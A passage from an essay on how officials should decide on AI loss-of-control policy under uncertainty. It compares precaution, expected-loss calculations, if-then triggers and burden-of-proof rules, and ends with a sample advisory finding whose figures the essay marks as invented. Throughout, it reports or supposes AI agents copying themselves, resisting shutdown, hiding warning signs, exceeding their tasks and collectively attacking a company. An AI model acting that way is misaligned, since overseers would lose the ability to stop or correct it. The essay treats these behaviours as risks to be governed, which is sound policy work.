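If acting needlessly and failing to act when needed would be equally harmful, the official should act when the probability that the threat is real is above 50 per cent. If failing to act would be 99 times as harmful, the threshold is 1 per cent. An adviser's estimate of 5 per cent could therefore justify a cheap reporting rule but not an expensive ban.

### Waiting for proof

Bengio and colleagues describe an evidence dilemma in which officials must risk either acting too early or waiting too long, because AI improves quickly while evidence about its risks emerges slowly. They deliberately recommend no policies, so officials still need a rule for deciding.

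The simplest rule is to wait for proof, and *Red teaming existential risk from AI* makes a good case for it. Forecasts up to five years ahead may be reasonable, but longer ones are too uncertain to be much use for policy, and governments have limited resources. Past experience doesn't suggest a high risk either, since humanity has never gone extinct, although this is less reassuring than it sounds because nobody would be left to record an extinction. Waiting also lets officials learn what they are regulating. A law written in 2023 would probably have dealt mostly with chatbots and included little about hundreds of agents working together.

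Policymakers can wait to act and still pay attention to the problem. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* recommends that they spend most of their time on more urgent AI risks but make sure they understand the existential one.

If officials wait for proof that AI is dangerous, the proof may be the disaster itself. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) observes that regulators often put off a decision until the evidence meets some required standard, and so avoid the question of what that standard should be. *Radical Optionality* warns that governments that act too late may no longer be able to govern AI in any meaningful way.

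### Precaution

Under the precautionary principle, a government may act against a grave threat before scientists have settled whether it is real. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) considers whether international law requires this for AI. It argues that the threat to humanity could in theory call for precautionary regulation because the science is unsettled, and criticises opponents who treat the uncertainty as a reason to do nothing.

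The principle makes most sense when harm can spread quickly. If infections in an epidemic double every three days, a government that waits a month for better data will face about a thousand times as many cases. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* suggests that regulators ask whether an AI risk could spread in this way. If it could, even an ordinary cost-benefit analysis may favour acting early. An agent that copied itself from server to server might spread this way.

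But precautionary measures also carry risks. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in his 2005 book *Laws of Fear* that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. Guarding against AI takeover favours halting development, but guarding against disease favours speeding it up, because AI might find cures. An official who thinks only about the worst outcome will tend to guard against whichever disaster comes to mind first.

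Jeffrey discusses a mathematical rule, minimax, that has the same weakness. It selects the option whose worst result is least bad, however unlikely that result is. He calls the rule "the counsel of extreme conservatism or pessimism".

### Expected loss

An official can multiply the loss from an event by its probability and compare measures by how much they reduce the result. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues claim that even a 5 per cent chance of the worst case should make loss of control a national priority. They may be right, but deciding which measures are worth taking also requires knowing what they cost and whether they work.

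Suppose that a measure removes a tenth of the risk. Let p be the probability of catastrophe, L the loss it would cause and C the cost of the measure. The measure is worth taking if

0.1 × p × L > C

In the 2023 project that brought believers and sceptics together, the median estimates of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 were 20 per cent and 0.12 per cent. The collider example used $500 trillion for the loss if humanity were destroyed. With these figures, the two groups should judge the measure as follows:

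| | At 20% | At 0.12% |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in the probability of catastrophe | 2 percentage points | 0.012 percentage points |
| How many times the cost the loss must be | 50 | About 8,300 |
| Most the measure should cost if the loss is $500 trillion | $10 trillion | $60 billion |

A $1 billion programme of outside testing that removed a tenth of the risk would easily be worth its cost whether the risk is 20 per cent or 0.12 per cent. Even at 0.12 per cent, it would break even if it removed one six-hundredth of the risk. A halt to training that cost $1 trillion would break even at 20 per cent if it removed 1 per cent of the risk. At 0.12 per cent, it would cost more than it was worth even if it removed the risk completely, because the whole expected loss is $600 billion.

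The result depends heavily on the $500 trillion estimate of the loss. Someone who also counts the lives of future generations may put the loss thousands of times higher, and then even the sceptics' probability could justify a halt. Whether to count those lives is a moral judgement, and an official who makes it should state it openly.

The calculation also leaves out any new risk that the measure creates. A halt in careful countries might move the work to careless ones, and outside testers who get access to a model could let a thief steal it. New Humanist's *He who fights monsters... and AI* worries that frightened democracies might reach for emergency powers and suspend freedoms. If a measure adds a probability n of an equally bad catastrophe, the condition becomes

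(0.1 × p − n) × L > C

Suppose that n is 0.05 percentage points. If the initial risk is 20 per cent, the measure still lowers the overall risk by 1.95 points. If the initial risk is 0.12 per cent, the measure raises the overall risk by 0.038 points, so it would be harmful even if it were free. Sceptics can therefore oppose a cheap measure and still care about preventing catastrophe.

A full calculation would include the benefits lost through delay, such as late medical treatments, and show who would be worse off. It would also count what officials learn from a measure as one of its benefits. Kaminski points out that risk regulation handles hard-to-quantify harms poorly and usually assumes that people will adopt a technology once its faults are fixed. Officials should at least consider whether people need the system.

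A further weakness is that the same probability can stand for very different states of knowledge. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) imagines someone who has seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. The die has at least one star and could have as many as four. If they had to give a single probability of rolling a star, they might reasonably say one in three, the share of stars on the sides they have seen.

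Lohn shows that two experts can both give a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe while knowing very different amounts. One might assign 25 per cent of the weight to evidence for catastrophe, 75 per cent to evidence against it and none to ignorance. The other might assign 0.1 per cent to evidence for, 0.3 per cent to evidence against and 99.6 per cent to ignorance. The expected loss is the same, but the second expert gives officials a much stronger reason to pay for research. Lohn suggests asking every expert to rate the evidence for and against catastrophe separately.

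### Agreed triggers

Officials can also agree now on what they will do if a particular warning sign appears, which policymakers call an "if-then" commitment. For example, if independent testers find that an agent can copy itself to outside servers and resist shutdown, the developer must stop training more capable models until it can prevent this. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues want organisations to decide on these responses before the warning signs reach a critical level.

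This rule lets people agree on a response without agreeing on whether it will ever be needed. In the 2023 project, the sceptics gave about a 1 per cent chance that testers would find such an agent by 2030. If they are right, a promise to impose a $1 trillion halt in that event has an expected cost of $10 billion. The discovery would also raise their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 0.12 per cent to about 1 per cent. The halt would then be worth its cost if it removed at least a fifth of the risk, whereas at 0.12 per cent it would not be worth its cost even if it removed all of the risk.

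A trigger only works if someone notices the sign in time. A capable system might hide it, or the danger might take a form that nobody listed. A developer that must stop if its tests find something has a reason to test less thoroughly. People may also change the rule once it becomes inconvenient, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to halt development, and voluntary promises are especially vulnerable to this. Officials can reduce these problems by setting the threshold and the response in law and having outsiders run the tests.

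I think triggers are the best of the four rules for most regulators deciding on expensive measures. Expected loss is good enough for choosing cheap measures they can take now.

### What both camps could accept

Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts whether 27 measures would reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democracy, CBRN threats and discrimination. Agreement varied with the risk:

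| Measure | Experts who agreed it would reduce the risk |
|---|---|
| Incident reports and sharing of security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessments before release | 70–86% |
| Outside audits before release | 62–87% |
| Limits set by outsiders that trigger a halt | 51–78% |
| Registration of large training runs in advance | 32–46% |

The survey did not ask about loss of control, and only about six of the experts worked in industry. Respondents also had to make the optimistic assumption that the law required each measure and that competent regulators oversaw it. The survey still helps rank the measures, because halts and registration did worse than reporting and audits even though Risto Uuk, whose institute had called for a pause, led the study.

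Incident reporting is the easiest measure for both camps to accept, because each can expect the reports to prove it right. Sceptics will have better evidence than they have now if agents rarely escape and do little harm when they do, as will believers if escapes become more frequent or harder to stop. Outside testing has the same advantage, and both measures also help against criminals and ordinary software faults. Some developers will object to the paperwork or worry about revealing security flaws, but officials can keep the reports confidential and set simpler rules for small companies.

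A halt to training is much more divisive because its costs would be large and immediate, while its benefits depend on whether the believers are right and whether other countries take part. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* describes the objection that no pause could last because the United States and China are desperately afraid of falling behind each other. A believer can reply that this fear is a reason to negotiate and verify a joint halt, and that it doesn't prove a halt is unnecessary.

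The Week's *Could regulations reduce the risk from Artificial Intelligence?* reports a narrower proposal from the columnist Ezra Klein, who wants to ban AI models from writing their own code. The ban would target recursive self-improvement without stopping all AI research. But developers already rely heavily on models to write code, so they would probably resist the ban almost as strongly as a halt to all research.

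### Who has to prove what

If nobody can show that a model is safe or unsafe, whether it can be sold depends on who has the burden of proof. The developer can sell it if the regulator must prove it unsafe, but not if the developer must first prove it safe.

It is reasonable to put the burden of proof on developers, because they know most about their models, control most of the evidence and profit from sales, while other people share the danger. *Should We Ban Artificial Superintelligence?* describes the case made by Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. Drug companies have to show that a medicine is safe before they sell it, which gives them a reason to invest in safety. Tegmark says that nuclear companies likewise have to show that a reactor will suffer a catastrophic meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. New Humanist reports that Anthropic, an AI developer,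 presumes future AI systems to be extremely dangerous until someone proves otherwise.

The comparison with drugs and reactors has a serious weakness. Researchers can count side effects in a drug trial, and nuclear engineers can measure how often a pump fails, but no agreed test can show that an AI will never escape control. A developer that had to prove this might never be allowed to release anything, so the rule could amount to a ban that no legislature had voted for. The rule would also favour large companies that can afford long safety assessments.

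Those who would put the burden of proof on regulators argue that a government must justify restrictions on what people do. Otherwise, officials could stop almost any new technology by imagining a disaster. But a regulator can't prove that a future model is dangerous. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* quotes a legislative document that described the targets of SB 1047, a Californian bill the governor vetoed in 2024, as models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". If regulators first had to prove harm from such a model, they could act only after a developer had built it.

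A third view is that courts should deal with harm after it occurs. The Week quotes a Washington Post editorial, according to which the threat of ruinous damages is enough to make AI companies careful. This approach would work well when an AI agent empties a customer's bank account. It would fail in a takeover, as Klein points out, because punishing the people responsible would not restore control. It could also fail in a smaller disaster if the damages exceeded the company's assets.

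A more sensible approach divides the burden of proof according to who can prove what. A developer should have to prove specific things about its current systems, for example that it can shut down every copy of an agent within an hour, or that its monitors catch most sabotage planted by outside testers. If it can't, it should restrict the agent's access until it can. The regulator should have to justify anything more drastic, such as a recall or a halt to training, but it should only need to show that the measure's expected benefits outweigh its drawbacks at the probabilities of catastrophe it considers credible, not that a catastrophe will happen.

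### A model finding

The following finding uses the definition of active loss suggested earlier. The two dissenting advisers and the figures for sabotage tests are invented.

> We assessed the possibility that, before the end of 2035, AI systems will operate for at least six months without any company or government being able to stop them, and cause more than 50 deaths or $1.4 billion in damage, whether or not a person released them deliberately. We find this credible enough to justify precautions, but we cannot give a reliable probability for it. Two groups of forecasters who spent weeks in 2023 studying a different question, whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, gave median estimates of 20 per cent and 0.12 per cent, which we have not averaged. We rely mainly on the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which about 700 agents took part without instructions to attack the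 company, and on British tests in which agents from two developers went beyond their assigned task. This evidence shows that agents can get past weak safeguards and work together against their instructions, but not that they could resist a determined effort to stop them. Two advisers dissent. One regards these events as ordinary security failures and considers the risk negligible, while the other thinks the outcome we assessed is more likely than not and expects later systems to hide the warning signs. We would consider the risk more serious if independent testers found that an agent could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown with normal safeguards switched on. We would consider it less serious if, for two years, developers detected at least 95 per cent of realistic sabotage attempts planted by outsiders, and serious incidents became rarer even as agents became more capable and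 more widely used. We will review this finding in 12 months, or within 30 days of any incident in which a developer cannot stop its own agents. Elected representatives should decide how much of this risk the public accepts.
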